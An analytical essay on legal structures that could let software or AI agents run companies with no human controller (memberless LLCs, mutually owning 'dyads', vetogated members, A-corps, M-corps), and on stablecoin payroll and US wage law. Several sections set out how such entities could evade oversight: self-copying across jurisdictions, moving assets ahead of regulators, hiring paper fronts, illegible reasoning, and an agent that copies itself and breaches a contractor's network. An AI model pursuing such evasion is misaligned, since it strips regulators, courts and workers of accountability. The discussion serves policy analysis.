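Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. He relied partly on New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in his view a company with no members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions, and that New York's dissolution section covers situations in which a memberless LLC survives. Bayern's argument seems stronger,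 because courts generally don't treat definitions as rules. The model act's definitions are also circular, since a "member-managed" company is any company that isn't manager-managed, whether or not it has a member.

Scherer's broader objection is that the result would be absurd. Bayern responds by asking how the issue would reach a court. He imagines a robot whose memberless LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it and sue. Bayern doubts they would have a legal claim. He also asks what a court would do if they won, since giving the house back to the seller, who has already been paid, would hardly be fair.

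This example is a bit too favourable to his argument. A judge can order a company to wind up its affairs without reversing past transactions. An employer would also have many more potential challengers than a homeowner does. An unpaid fitter has a claim that neighbours lack, and so does a tax authority.

Dissolution would not end the company immediately, though. A dissolved LLC must first wind up by selling its assets, collecting what it is owed and paying its debts, and it can still sue and be sued. Bayern points out that winding up can take years and that people who are not members can carry it out, perhaps by following an algorithm. This is much less useful to an employer than to software that only holds property, because a company that keeps hiring fitters for new jobs is not winding up.

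### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a variant that avoids the 90-day rule. The founder creates two LLCs with the same kind of operating agreement, makes each a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, so the 90-day period never starts. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, calls such a pair a "dyad" in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki found Bayern's claim about permanently memberless LLCs questionable, but concluded that the dyad probably works in all or nearly all US states. LoPucki considers such companies a danger to humanity and had good reason to look for an obstacle, so this conclusion is fairly good evidence for Bayern's variant.

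Older company law restricts a similar arrangement. A Delaware corporation's majority-owned subsidiary can't vote the shares it holds in its parent, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such ban, but one might not matter anyway, since neither company in the pair ever needs to vote.

The control test would stop the dyad from opening a US bank account, since neither company has an individual to name. The 25% ownership test alone wouldn't block the account, even though the bank would look through company A to its owner, B, then through B to its owner, A, and never reach a person.

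*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes identity checks for people, companies and machines that would make this a general rule. If an entity's chain of control, whether made of shell companies or software, did not end in a natural person or an accountable fiduciary, the system would hold the entity dormant. This would leave LLC law unchanged and would stop the dyad only at services that ran the check.

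Wyoming requires a natural person to control every DAO LLC, which rules out both of Bayern's structures for companies that register as DAOs. But the requirement is in the DAO supplement, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary Wyoming LLC, even one that uses software without disclosing it.

### Members who cannot interfere

A company can also have many human members and still be out of their control. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen mostly at random and paid a small sum to join. Its operating agreement requires 990 votes to change the agreement or make a new business decision. Twenty members accept a further payment to promise to vote no on everything. At most 980 members can then vote yes, so the software carries on under the original agreement indefinitely.

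He calls such obstacles "vetogates", a term from the study of how bills fail in legislatures. A milder version needs only four supporters of the project, all of whom must consent before anyone interferes with the software. This is more secure than keeping the founder as the only member, since the founder could then rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money. In a piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously.

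One difference for an employer is that each of the 1,000 members is a human whom a court can question, and any of them may have grounds to ask a judge to dissolve a deadlocked company. But judges rarely grant such requests, and a member with a 0.1% stake has little reason to pay for the lawsuit. The bank's ownership test would not identify any of them either. Such a company would have human owners but no human controller, much like a large DAO whose token holders never vote.

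Bayern also stresses that a single permissive state would be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to disputes about its internal government, so a memberless LLC valid in Virginia would probably be valid in Ohio. The doctrine covers only internal matters, so the company couldn't use it to choose its wage law, and a fitter in Ohio would keep whatever protection Ohio gives workers.

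### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a company in which software makes the decisions without human participation. Its creator must also have lost the ability to modify the software. A company whose founder keeps an upgrade key doesn't count, even if the founder rarely uses it.

LoPucki thinks corporations can easily avoid the requirement that their directors be natural persons, which was supposed to make them harder than LLCs to hand over to software. Delaware's statute lets a corporation's founding document provide for management by something other than a board. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document states that it has no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, manages it. Delaware's filing office accepted the document, but a court might still object. LoPucki also cites other scholars who read the statute the same way. If that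 reading is right, the natural-person requirement applies only to corporations that choose to have a board.

The article mainly argues that a company gives software an identity. A program that extorted Bitcoin could hold the money, but it would struggle to rent a warehouse, sue a customer or buy equipment from a legitimate supplier. It could invent a human to do these things, but that would be fraud, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. A company avoids both problems, and it can send a different representative each time without anyone finding this strange. Employees who get their instructions by email would probably find it even less strange.

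LoPucki gives three reasons why a company that no human controls is more dangerous than one controlled by even an unscrupulous human. It may feel no sympathy for the people it harms, and so consider options that almost any human would reject. Nobody can imprison or shame it. And it can copy itself by duplicating its code and registering another company, which took an hour in some places and cost as little as $70 in others.

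Copying also makes it hard to ban. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of prohibiting algorithmic entities. One with a copy in every jurisdiction could expect a single copy to survive. (More exactly, the chance that at least one survives is about 65%, assuming the decisions are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because governments often follow each other's lead.)

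The article predicts that such companies will do best in crime, where having no one to arrest is the biggest advantage. It also lists reasons people might create them, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and the chance to escape blame. If a founder tells the software only to maximize profit and then gives up control, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crimes it later commits.

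LoPucki had little hope of reform, because governments earn money by selling company registrations and compete to make them attractive. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue this way in 2005. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make US companies identify the humans who controlled them had been before Congress for nine years, and he gave it little chance of passing. His pessimism looked mistaken when the Corporate Transparency Act passed in 2021, but it seems more justified now that the Treasury has stopped requiring US companies to report who controls them.

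### How much difference one human makes

Bayern's main reply is that software gains almost nothing from a memberless company, because it can already do all the same things through an ordinary LLC with one willing human owner who approves whatever it proposes. LoPucki answers that the owner might refuse at some point, can go to prison and is much harder to copy than a program.

Both seem right about different collaborators. A founder who reads the accounts and worries about prosecution is a real restraint. Someone who takes a monthly fee to sign documents without reading them is hardly a restraint before the police get involved, and after that is useful mainly as a witness. Much of what LoPucki fears could therefore happen in companies that have a human owner on paper. A law against memberless companies would still help a little, because investigators would have somebody to start with.

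Bayern also thinks the law should address harm when it occurs and leave the form of the company alone. He notes that people have used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive real estate, and nobody concludes that LLC statutes are absurd. A memberless company would remain subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which considers whether AI systems should have rights like those of humans, also relies on the state's power to dissolve companies. It treats companies as the easy case, arguing that governments create corporate persons and can dissolve them at their discretion, so an AI-run corporation comes with an off-switch. This answer is strong for a single company but weaker for one with copies in three jurisdictions, since dissolving one copy leaves the other two.

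Leaving the company doesn't necessarily protect the founder either. Bayern points out that an LLC doesn't excuse people from liability for their own negligence, so someone who releases a dangerous system could be liable with or without a company. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. An unpaid or injured worker would still have to find the founder, and Bayern notes that operating agreements are private and outsiders don't normally see them.

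The control test is now also an obstacle to such a company opening a bank account. Bayern assumed in 2014 that a memberless LLC could open one, and LoPucki assumed that employees could open one for it. To meet the test, the software could hire a human treasurer and name them as its controller. If the treasurer really managed the money, the company would have a human controller, though one whom the software had recruited and might be able to dismiss. If the treasurer only signed forms, the company would be giving the bank a false answer and would have become a concealed employer.

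### Delaware's draft and Argentina's proposal

Bayern's structures stretch statutes that lawmakers wrote for humans. In 2026 two governments considered doing the same thing openly.

A draft bill in Delaware would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, and allow an AI agent to be its legally recognized manager. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that these companies would operate as tests under state supervision, known as a regulatory sandbox. Other states already recognize businesses governed by blockchain software, but Delaware's draft is unusual in naming AI agents as managers. The bill would matter more in Delaware than in most places because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

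The proposal has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic, but as of 19 November nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly.

A company managed by an AI can still have a human owner, since a person could own an Artificial Intelligence Company without making any of its decisions. Delaware also can't change the federal rule for banks, so if a company's only manager were an AI agent, its owners would probably have to give someone real authority over the company or do without a US bank account.

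State supervision is the draft's main advantage over Bayern's memberless LLC, which no official would have reason to notice. Regulators would know which companies had AI managers and would receive records from them. But the draft would exempt many of those records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. A fitter who wanted to know whether any human reviews the software's decisions about pay might have no way to find out, even though the answer was in a government file. Some secrecy is reasonable, since companies won't readily hand over trade secrets that competitors can request, but it is harder to justify for basic facts such as who is responsible for the company.

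*Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further in June 2026, calling for "non-human corporations" run completely by AI agents. For an employer, the duties the law would leave with humans matter more than the slogan. A company with no human manager might still need one person to represent it in court and another to answer for its compliance with money-laundering rules. These people would be human principals in the sense that they answer for the company, even if none of them ever chose whom to hire.

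Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed statutes that prevent courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing artificial intelligence, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, sees these laws as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood and expects more such debates. Markovic counts at least four states that ban AI personhood. These bans barely affect the companies that Bayern and LoPucki describe, because the legal person in each case is an ordinary LLC or corporation that owns the software.

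### AI managers with human owners

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib make the most developed case for recognizing AI-run companies. Their proposed algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", would have AI managers and identifiable human owners. LoPucki would not count it as an algorithmic entity if its owners could replace the software. The A-corp is meant partly to trace each action to a human, but Arbel and colleagues think this won't be enough, because AI agents increasingly make decisions that no human considered or could easily have prevented. They also want the law to be able to deter the AI agents themselves.

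The obstacle to punishing an AI is working out which AI did what. In one example, a user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none admits responsibility. A court couldn't tell which agent to punish, and punishing the wrong one would deter nobody.

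The A-corp proposal uses property to give AI agents a reason to be careful about whom they let into a company. An AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If A-corps hold these resources, and only an agent with the company's digital certificate can spend them, the agents in charge could lose everything by admitting one with different goals. Companies that are careless about this should eventually run out of money. The survivors, by this reasoning, should behave like single agents with consistent goals and avoid breaking the law when a fine would cost them more than they gained.

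This directly answers LoPucki's claim that nobody can deter such a company. Anything that needs money to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid losing it, so prison isn't the only deterrent. An unpaid fitter would also be better off than with a memberless LLC, because the fitter could sue a company with assets and a known owner. But the argument depends on agents being unable to keep useful resources outside the company, and the authors don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

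Bayern makes a more modest case for experimentation. Vending machines with no owner might charge less, since nobody needs a profit from them. An organization that gives grants for verified mathematical proofs might want a program to choose the winners so that no insider can favour a friend. These uses are reasonable, but most don't require an organization with no human in charge. A charity with a board could adopt the same program and promise not to interfere.

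*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises a different objection, that legal personality for AI could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing. In payroll, such a front could be a company that hires a thousand people, keeps a week's wages in its treasury and passes everything else to whoever set it up. The identifiable owners in the A-corp proposal are a partial answer, but only if they can be made to pay when the company can't, and ordinary company law usually protects owners from that liability.

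### Companies that copy themselves

In December 2026 Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, revived LoPucki's concern about copying. They call AI-run companies machine corporations, or "M-corps". In their main scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one, the group files several court challenges at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

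The Marshall Islands is a slightly odd choice for this scenario because founders of DAO companies there must pass an identity check. Thousands of registrations would require either thousands of willing people or a few who registered repeatedly, and a registrar ought to notice the repeat founders. The scenario is more plausible in a jurisdiction that doesn't check founders' identities. Still, one identified founder could probably start many companies before anyone had reason to object.

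Hoel and Aguirre also argue that M-corps would have an unfair advantage over human competitors. Both can compare the profit from breaking a rule with the likely fine, but a human manager must also consider prison. Suppose an employer could save $1 million by underpaying its workers, with a 20% chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so a company that cared only about money would underpay. A human manager who also faced a small chance of a prison sentence might well decide against it. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the fine is too low. If it were $6 million, the expected fine would be $1.2 million, and the same company would pay its workers properly.

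That reply works only if the company still has $6 million when the court tries to collect. The disagreement between the two camps therefore depends largely on whether courts can reach the assets before software moves them. If they can, fines should deter an AI-run company about as well as they deter any other firm. But if the company can move its whole treasury to sister companies within minutes, fining or dissolving it has almost no effect.

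Prosecutors would also have trouble with evidence. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended. In an M-corp, the nearest equivalent would be the AI's reasoning logs, which could contain millions or even billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. Hoel and Aguirre want to ban reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm.

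Hoel and Aguirre mainly propose that no company should exist without a human who really controls it, who answers for its conduct and whom the authorities can identify. They would apply this rule wherever a company is registered or operates. Wyoming has a similar rule for DAO companies, but theirs is stronger because the human must be identifiable. Their rule would prohibit the memberless LLC and the dyad, and probably the company with 1,000 powerless members.

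They also propose a national registry that would give each AI agent an identifier, like a number plate, linked to a human supervisor. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a similar register that would link each AI system to at least one identified legal person. They note that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their wording is broader than Hoel and Aguirre's, since a company is also a legal person. A register that accepted companies would need another rule to stop the chain from ending in a dyad.

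Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from accepting money to act as the accountable human. The second gap seems more serious when the company is an employer, because a business that already pays a thousand people to fit shelves could easily pay one more to sign its forms. Criminal liability might make that person expensive to hire, but people already lend their names to shell companies despite the risk.

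They also suggest using banks as a backstop. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, could update its rules so that M-corps lose access to bank accounts. That would hurt a company that pays its staff by bank transfer much more than one that keeps its treasury in stablecoins and pays its workers directly from a self-custodial wallet.

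## How wages are paid in stablecoins

Most stablecoin payroll that companies now advertise still relies on a bank or a payroll company. An employer can pay in ordinary money and have a provider convert it for the worker, sign up with a payroll company that pays out stablecoins, or send tokens from its own wallet or smart contract directly to workers' wallets. With direct payment, no intermediary asks who runs the employer.

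### Ordinary money in, tokens out

Suppose Shelfworks pays its fitters by direct deposit from a bank account, and one of them, Luis, would rather have USDC. In late November 2026 Coinbase added this option to Coinbase Wallet, its self-custodial wallet app. *Coinbase Wallet Introduces Paycheck Direct Deposit To USDC* (Faridi, 2026) describes the steps. The app creates a US account number and routing number for Luis, who writes them on the usual direct deposit form. Shelfworks sends dollars to that account. The service converts them to USDC one for one, with no conversion fee, and sends the tokens to Luis's wallet on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. He can do this with all or part of his pay. Shelfworks doesn't have to know anything about cryptocurrency, and may not notice that Luis isn't using a bank.

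Luis might give up some protection. In March, Coinbase added a separate direct deposit feature for its exchange accounts. The feature uses a virtual account that is not a bank account, so federal deposit insurance may not cover the money, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

Deel, a payroll company, lets employers offer salaries in stablecoins. In February MoonPay (2026), a firm that converts between ordinary money and cryptocurrency, announced that it would convert salaries for Deel and deliver them to workers' self-custodial wallets, starting with salaries in pounds. By May employees in 25 countries could take part of their net salary in stablecoins and the rest in their bank account, according to Deel's *Your Team Can Get Paid Their Way* (2026). Employers pay $10 a month for each employee who uses the option.

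Deel's contractors can also hold their pay in a stablecoin wallet built into Deel's app. According to the payments company Stripe, the employer pays Deel by direct debit, and Stripe's subsidiary Bridge converts the dollars into DLUSD, a stablecoin made for Deel. The tokens then arrive in the contractor's wallet, where the contractor sees only a dollar balance. Eco, a stablecoin company, says that only contractors who have passed Deel's know-your-customer check can use the wallet.

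When the money starts in a US bank account, the bank has already checked who is behind the employer, and the company that converts the money normally identifies the worker. A memberless LLC that couldn't open a bank account therefore couldn't pay anyone this way.

### Payroll companies that accept stablecoins

Since January 2026 employers have also been able to fund their Deel payroll from a stablecoin treasury. Bramwell (2026), in *Deel Announces Stablecoin Salary Payouts, New Head of Crypto*, reports that employees can choose to be paid in ordinary money or stablecoins, regardless of which the employer used. An employer whose customers pay in stablecoins could therefore pay wages without a bank account of its own, provided Deel accepted it as a customer.

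The payroll company then does much of what the bank did before. At the payment firm MoonPay, for example, a business fills in an online form with company information, documents, details of its beneficial owners and answers to a questionnaire, according to the firm's instructions for developers. MoonPay then reviews and verifies the answers and decides whether to approve the business. A payroll company may ask for something different, but one that moves money through firms like this will probably have to satisfy their rules as well as its own.

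This process is less certain than a US bank's to find a human controller. The customer due diligence rule doesn't list payroll companies, and a payroll company that asked only for the names of large owners might get none from a DAO. But a payroll company sees who works for its customer and what each worker earns, so it is better placed than a bank to notice that a company with 1,000 fitters doesn't seem to have any managers.

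Deel also works as an employer of record, meaning that it or a local partner becomes the worker's legal employer while the client directs the work. If Shelfworks hired Luis this way, his legal employer would be a company with human managers, even if software chose all his jobs. This might be the easiest way for an open employer to give its workers someone responsible for their wages, though Deel would still want to know who its client was.

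### Direct payment from the employer's wallet

In the remaining arrangement, Shelfworks holds USDC itself and sends it to addresses its fitters supplied. The network doesn't identify Shelfworks, its founder or the fitters, although an exchange will probably identify a fitter who later sells the tokens.

Shelfworks first has to get stablecoins. If its customers pay in USDC, it already has them. If they pay by card or bank transfer, Shelfworks needs an account to receive the money and then has to buy stablecoins, probably from an exchange that will ask who is buying. Most people who want a shelf put up are likely to pay in ordinary money. The share of US consumers who use cryptocurrency for payments fell between 2021 and 2024, according to the Kansas City Fed (2025), mainly because the share who used it only to send money to friends or family fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. Collecting money without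 a bank may well be harder for a business like Shelfworks than paying it out. An employer that sells software or online services to cryptocurrency companies would have less trouble.

Keeping a payroll in a wallet with a single key is risky because anyone who steals the key can take everything. Larger treasuries often use a multisignature wallet, a smart contract that releases money only when a payment is signed with a minimum number of keys, such as three out of five. One key holder proposes a payment, others inspect and sign it, and the contract sends the money once it has three valid signatures. This protects against a dishonest employee only if different people hold the keys. The contract can't verify that, so a single program could hold all five.

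A batch payment lets an employer cover the whole payroll with one approval instead of signing 1,000 payments one at a time, which would be tedious for a human but not for software. The employer prepares a list of addresses and amounts, authorizes a smart contract to spend the total, and submits the list. The contract then sends $1,500 to each address within a single transaction. Usually either all of the payments go through or none do, so the payroll can't stop halfway with 400 people unpaid. However, one faulty entry, such as an address that the issuer has frozen, can hold up everyone's wages until somebody removes it. Ethereum also limits how much computation fits in a transaction, so 1,000 payments would probably need several batches.

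Once the network has confirmed a payment, the employer can't take it back. If the list contains an extra zero and Luis receives $15,000, Shelfworks can only ask him to return $13,500. A US employer that makes the same mistake by direct deposit has a few days to request a reversal. Tokens sent to a mistyped address are lost for good if nobody holds the key to that address.

Irreversible payment is good for workers who worry that their employer will claw wages back. It is more dangerous for an employer with no person checking the payment list, since a software error could send a month's wages to the wrong addresses within minutes. BVNK's *Stablecoin Utility Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a YouGov survey, lists irreversible transactions among the things stablecoin holders dislike.

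### Pay by the second

Smart contracts can also pay wages continuously. The contract records a pay rate and a starting time. Whenever anyone looks up the worker's balance, the contract multiplies the rate by the number of seconds that have passed, adds the result to that balance and subtracts it from the employer's. This avoids sending a payment every second, which would be very expensive. One transaction starts the "stream" of wages and another stops it.

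A wage of $1,500 a month is $18,000 a year. Spread over the 31,536,000 seconds in a 365-day year, that is about $0.000571 a second, day and night, or $49.32 a day. The smallest unit of USDC is a millionth of a dollar, so if the contract rounded the rate down to 570 millionths a second, Luis would lose about $24 a year. To avoid this, the employer can "wrap" its USDC by depositing it in exchange for the same amount of a second token with 18 decimal places. Luis later exchanges that token back into USDC.

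Streaming reduces what a worker can lose if the employer disappears. Under monthly pay, Luis could be owed $1,500 on the day before payday. With a stream, he would already have received nearly everything he had earned. But a stream pays Luis at the same rate whether he is working or asleep. The employer can end it at any moment, and it stops if the employer's deposit runs out.

### A DAO that pays its contributors

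ENS DAO, which governs the Ethereum Name Service, has paid contributors by the second since 2024. The service sells readable names that stand in for long blockchain addresses. The DAO's token holders chose nine teams to build and maintain related software, with budgets of $200,000 to $700,000 a year, totaling $3.6 million. ENS DAO's *[EP5.2] [Executable] Commence Streams for Service Providers* describes how the payments work.

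The treasury streams about 11.4 cents a second to a management wallet, which streams the money on to the teams. Any transaction from the management wallet needs signatures from three of its five keys. Three stewards and a secretary hold four of the keys, and the DAO's own voting contract holds the fifth, so at least two of the human key holders must agree before anyone can change a team's pay.

The designers also limited how much a hacker could take by having the treasury wrap only a small part of its USDC at a time. When less than 21 days of payments remain wrapped, anyone can trigger a separate top-up contract to wrap another 50 days' worth. A hacker who broke the streaming contracts could take at most about 50 days of funding, or roughly $500,000. One who also broke the top-up contract could take up to 18 months' worth.

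The blockchain doesn't require ENS to know whom it is paying, but ENS required each team to pass a basic know-your-customer and sanctions check before its first payment. This check identifies the people who receive the money but does not identify the people behind the payer. The lawyer for ENS Labs, the company that develops the service, also drafted an agreement for the teams.

In 2025 the DAO raised the budget to $4.5 million a year for eight teams and kept the same keys and identity checks, according to ENS DAO's *[EP 6.13] [Executable]*. The payments stopped that August because the automatic top-ups failed after the firm behind the streaming system moved some of its internal services, and nobody was monitoring the backup. The wrapped money ran out on 8 August, and the teams' streams ended the next day. Anybody could have triggered a top-up while money remained, but apparently nobody noticed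 in time. Token holders had to vote on a repair, and the streams restarted on 12 September, almost 34 days after they stopped. By then ENS owed the teams about $416,000 in back pay.

This suggests that a payroll contract can't simply be left to run without people. The ENS contracts ran as written, but people had to diagnose the failure, work out what each team had lost and approve the back pay. An AI agent could perhaps do most of this now, but a fixed program couldn't, and workers relying on one would have had nobody to ask about their missing pay.

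The teams are contractors with agreed budgets, so their payments are closer to business invoices than to wages. ENS also pays individuals. In April 2025 one of its working groups asked for $589,000 in USDC and 100,000 of the DAO's own tokens to cover costs including pay for stewards and a secretary, according to *Voting Period Bulletin*. In 2026 token holders approved a third season of payments to teams, with a budget of up to 20% of the service's recent revenue, under a proposal by coltron.eth, in *[6.42] [Social] SPP3*. ENS pays out millions of dollars a year without a payroll company, but many people are involved in running the process. A named committee recommends which teams to fund, and token holders vote on its recommendation.

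### The cost of paying 1,000 workers

Suppose Shelfworks pays 1,000 fitters $1,500 each a month, for a total of $1.5 million. On Ethereum, the fee for sending these wages depends on gas, the network's unit of computation. A stablecoin transfer uses up to about 65,000 units of gas, each priced in gwei, or billionths of an ether (Ethereum's own currency).

On 26 November 2026 the market ticker on Basis Desk's *Polygon Brings Open Money Stack to Base* (2026) showed gas at 0.26 gwei and ether at $1,703. At those prices, a transfer using 65,000 gas would have cost 2.9 cents, and the whole payroll about $29. On 9 November the ticker on Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026) showed gas at 1.0 gwei and ether at $2,126, so the same payroll would have cost $138. Batching the transfers would reduce both totals, probably by around a third, because each separate transaction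 carries a fixed charge.

Solana, another network that carries USDC, charges a basic fee of 0.000005 SOL per signature. At the 26 November price of $71.23 per SOL, that is 0.036 cents a payment, or 36 cents for all 1,000 workers. The sender may add a tip to get priority when the network is busy. Paying someone who has never held USDC on Solana can also require a deposit of up to about 15 cents, so the first payroll might cost around $145 more.

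The table assumes round figures of 50 cents for a domestic direct deposit and $30 for an international wire. Actual prices vary a lot between banks.

| Route | Fee per worker | Fee for 1,000 workers | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 9 November prices | 13.8 cents | $138 | Minutes |
| Ethereum, 26 November prices | 2.9 cents | $29 | Minutes |
| Solana, 26 November prices | 0.036 cents | $0.36 | Seconds |
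| Domestic direct deposit | 50 cents (assumed) | $500 | One or two business days |
| International wire | $30 (assumed) | $30,000 | One to five business days |
| Deel's stablecoin option | $10 a month | $10,000, on top of its other charges | Minutes |

Paying workers in the United States over Ethereum at the lower price, instead of by direct deposit, saves $471 a month, or about 0.03% of the payroll, which is too little to matter. Paying workers across borders could save around 2% compared with wires, although cheaper services than wires exist and the worker may have to pay to turn the tokens into local money. Deel's fee is hundreds of times the cost of sending the tokens on Ethereum at the lower price, so an employer that uses Deel is paying almost entirely for conversion, paperwork and compliance. An employer that pays directly avoids the $10,000 fee but has to do that work itself, including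 whatever wage law requires.

Network fees can also jump. At a gas price of 50 gwei, which Ethereum often exceeded in 2021, each transfer would cost about $5.53 at the November price of ether, and paying 1,000 people would cost more than $5,500 in fees. Software could wait a few hours for the gas price to fall or use a cheaper network. Fees are very unlikely to stop an employer from paying that many people directly.

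### How common it is

The available surveys mostly cover people who work in cryptocurrency or freelancers who are open to it. Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, surveys pay in the industry. Its *Blockchain Compensation Survey 2024* (Zurick, 2025) reports that 9.6% of respondents were paid in cryptocurrency in 2024, up from 3% in 2023. USDC made up 63% of these salaries and USDT 28.6%.

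Pantera had more than 1,600 responses from 77 countries, so 9.6% is only about 150 people. Of the respondents, 99% worked in cryptocurrency, the industry where workers should be most willing to accept tokens. Pantera collected the data from startups and members of the cryptocurrency community, and some of the increase could come from differences between the people who answered in 2023 and those who answered in 2024. Blockworks' headline for the 2023 results, *Almost no one wants to be paid in crypto*, also slightly overstates the findings, because most of those workers received ordinary money but many may never have had a choice.

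Payroll companies have since widened the choice of stablecoins. Zurick noted that none of the major payroll providers offered USDT. Deel now does, as Bramwell (2026) reported in August in *Deel Enables Stablecoin Payouts to Plasma One*.

Stripe surveyed a broader group of more than 2,300 independent workers in 20 countries. *Why global workers are driving demand for stablecoin payouts*, by Kulkarni and Martins-Collum, reports that 57% would accept stablecoins if platforms offered them. In emerging markets, 18% already received some. The respondents were gig workers, contractors, creators, freelancers and marketplace sellers, according to Stripe's *What platform economy workers want from cross-border payouts*. Stripe sells stablecoin payouts to the platforms that pay these people, so it has an interest in finding demand. The 57% may also include workers who would accept stablecoins but prefer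 a bank transfer.

YouGov surveyed 4,658 adults in 15 countries for BVNK, which provides the technology for Deel's stablecoin salaries. All of them had held some cryptocurrency in the past year or intended to buy some, but only 54% had held stablecoins. BVNK's report nevertheless describes the sample as more than 4,600 stablecoin holders. Freelancers, gig workers and sellers who received stablecoins got about 35% of their annual earnings that way.

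Deel's own numbers are probably a better guide to what workers do when they have the option. In May 2026 it said that 10,000 contractors received their pay in stablecoins, which is about 0.7% of the 1.5 million workers that Stripe says are on Deel. The two figures may come from different months, and Deel didn't offer stablecoins to all of those workers, but the share is far below 57%. Bramwell reports that Deel paid out $250 million in cryptocurrency in 2025. If roughly 10,000 people shared that money, they received an average of about $25,000 each, which looks more like a main income than an experiment.

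Estimates for the whole economy are lower still. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* puts payroll and remittances in stablecoins at about $90 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the more than $100 trillion in all such payments. Wages are only part of the $90 billion. The Kansas City Fed's *What are stablecoins used for today* estimates that payments of every kind, including payroll, account for 0.7% of the stablecoins in existence, though Franklin Noll, who wrote it, says the estimate involves some guesswork. Both calculations draw on work by the same data company, Artemis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

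PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Adoption Runs Into the Treasury Back Office* (2026) reports that 13% of medium-sized firms use stablecoins and more than 40% have discussed or tested them. These figures cover any business use, such as paying suppliers, so the share of firms that pay wages in stablecoins is presumably smaller.

None of these sources measures how many people receive wages directly from an employer's wallet, the only arrangement here that avoids a check on the employer. Many workers may not want to manage a wallet. In one Stripe pilot, 90% of independent workers chose to receive their money in Link, Stripe's digital wallet, instead of setting up their own. If shelf fitters made the same choice, Shelfworks could still send the tokens from its own wallet, but most payments would go to a company that keeps records.

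## What wage law demands when pay is a token

Shelfworks can cheaply pay 1,000 people in USDC, but US law might not count all of it as wages. Federal and state rules govern the form of an employee's pay as well as the amount, and employers must withhold taxes that the government accepts only in dollars. Most of these duties do not apply to independent contractors.

### Cash, or something payable at par

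The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) is the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Employers must pay both "in cash or negotiable instrument payable at par", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). A negotiable instrument is a document such as a cheque, and "at par" means the worker gets its full face value. J. J. Keller's *§531.27 Payment in cash or its equivalent required* (2026) reproduces the same wording, so the rule is still current. An employer can also count the reasonable cost of board and lodging, and in some jobs part of the worker's tips, towards the minimum wage.

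A stablecoin doesn't fit either category well. USDC is a claim on dollars, but Circle redeems it directly only for approved customers. Everyone else has to sell it at the market price, which is nearly always very close to a dollar. But one weekend in March 2023, after a bank holding some of Circle's reserves failed, USDC briefly traded below 90 cents. Someone paid exactly the minimum wage in USDC that weekend, who needed to spend it then, would have ended up with less than the minimum.

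An older rule against paying workers in scrip looks worse for tokens. Employers in mining and mill towns used to pay in scrip or metal tokens that workers could spend only at the company store. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employers can't use scrip or tokens to pay required wages, or make a worker bear the loss if the scrip or tokens are lost or destroyed. The rule wasn't written with blockchains in mind, and Luis can sell USDC to anyone who wants it. Still, if a court applied the rule to stablecoins and Luis lost the key to his wallet, Shelfworks might have to pay part of his wages again.

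The federal rule protects only the minimum wage and overtime, so an employer can pay anything above that in another form. Suppose Luis is an employee who works 40 hours a week, or about 173 hours a month. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, Shelfworks must pay him about $1,257 in dollars. Federal law would let it pay the remaining $243 of his $1,500 monthly pay in USDC.

State law can be stricter, and the FLSA leaves it in force. California's Labor Code, for example, covers all wages, not just the minimum wage. If an employer there pays with a cheque or a similar promise of money, the worker must be able to cash it on demand, without a discount, at an established place of business in the state. A token that the worker has to sell on an exchange for a fee would probably fail that test.

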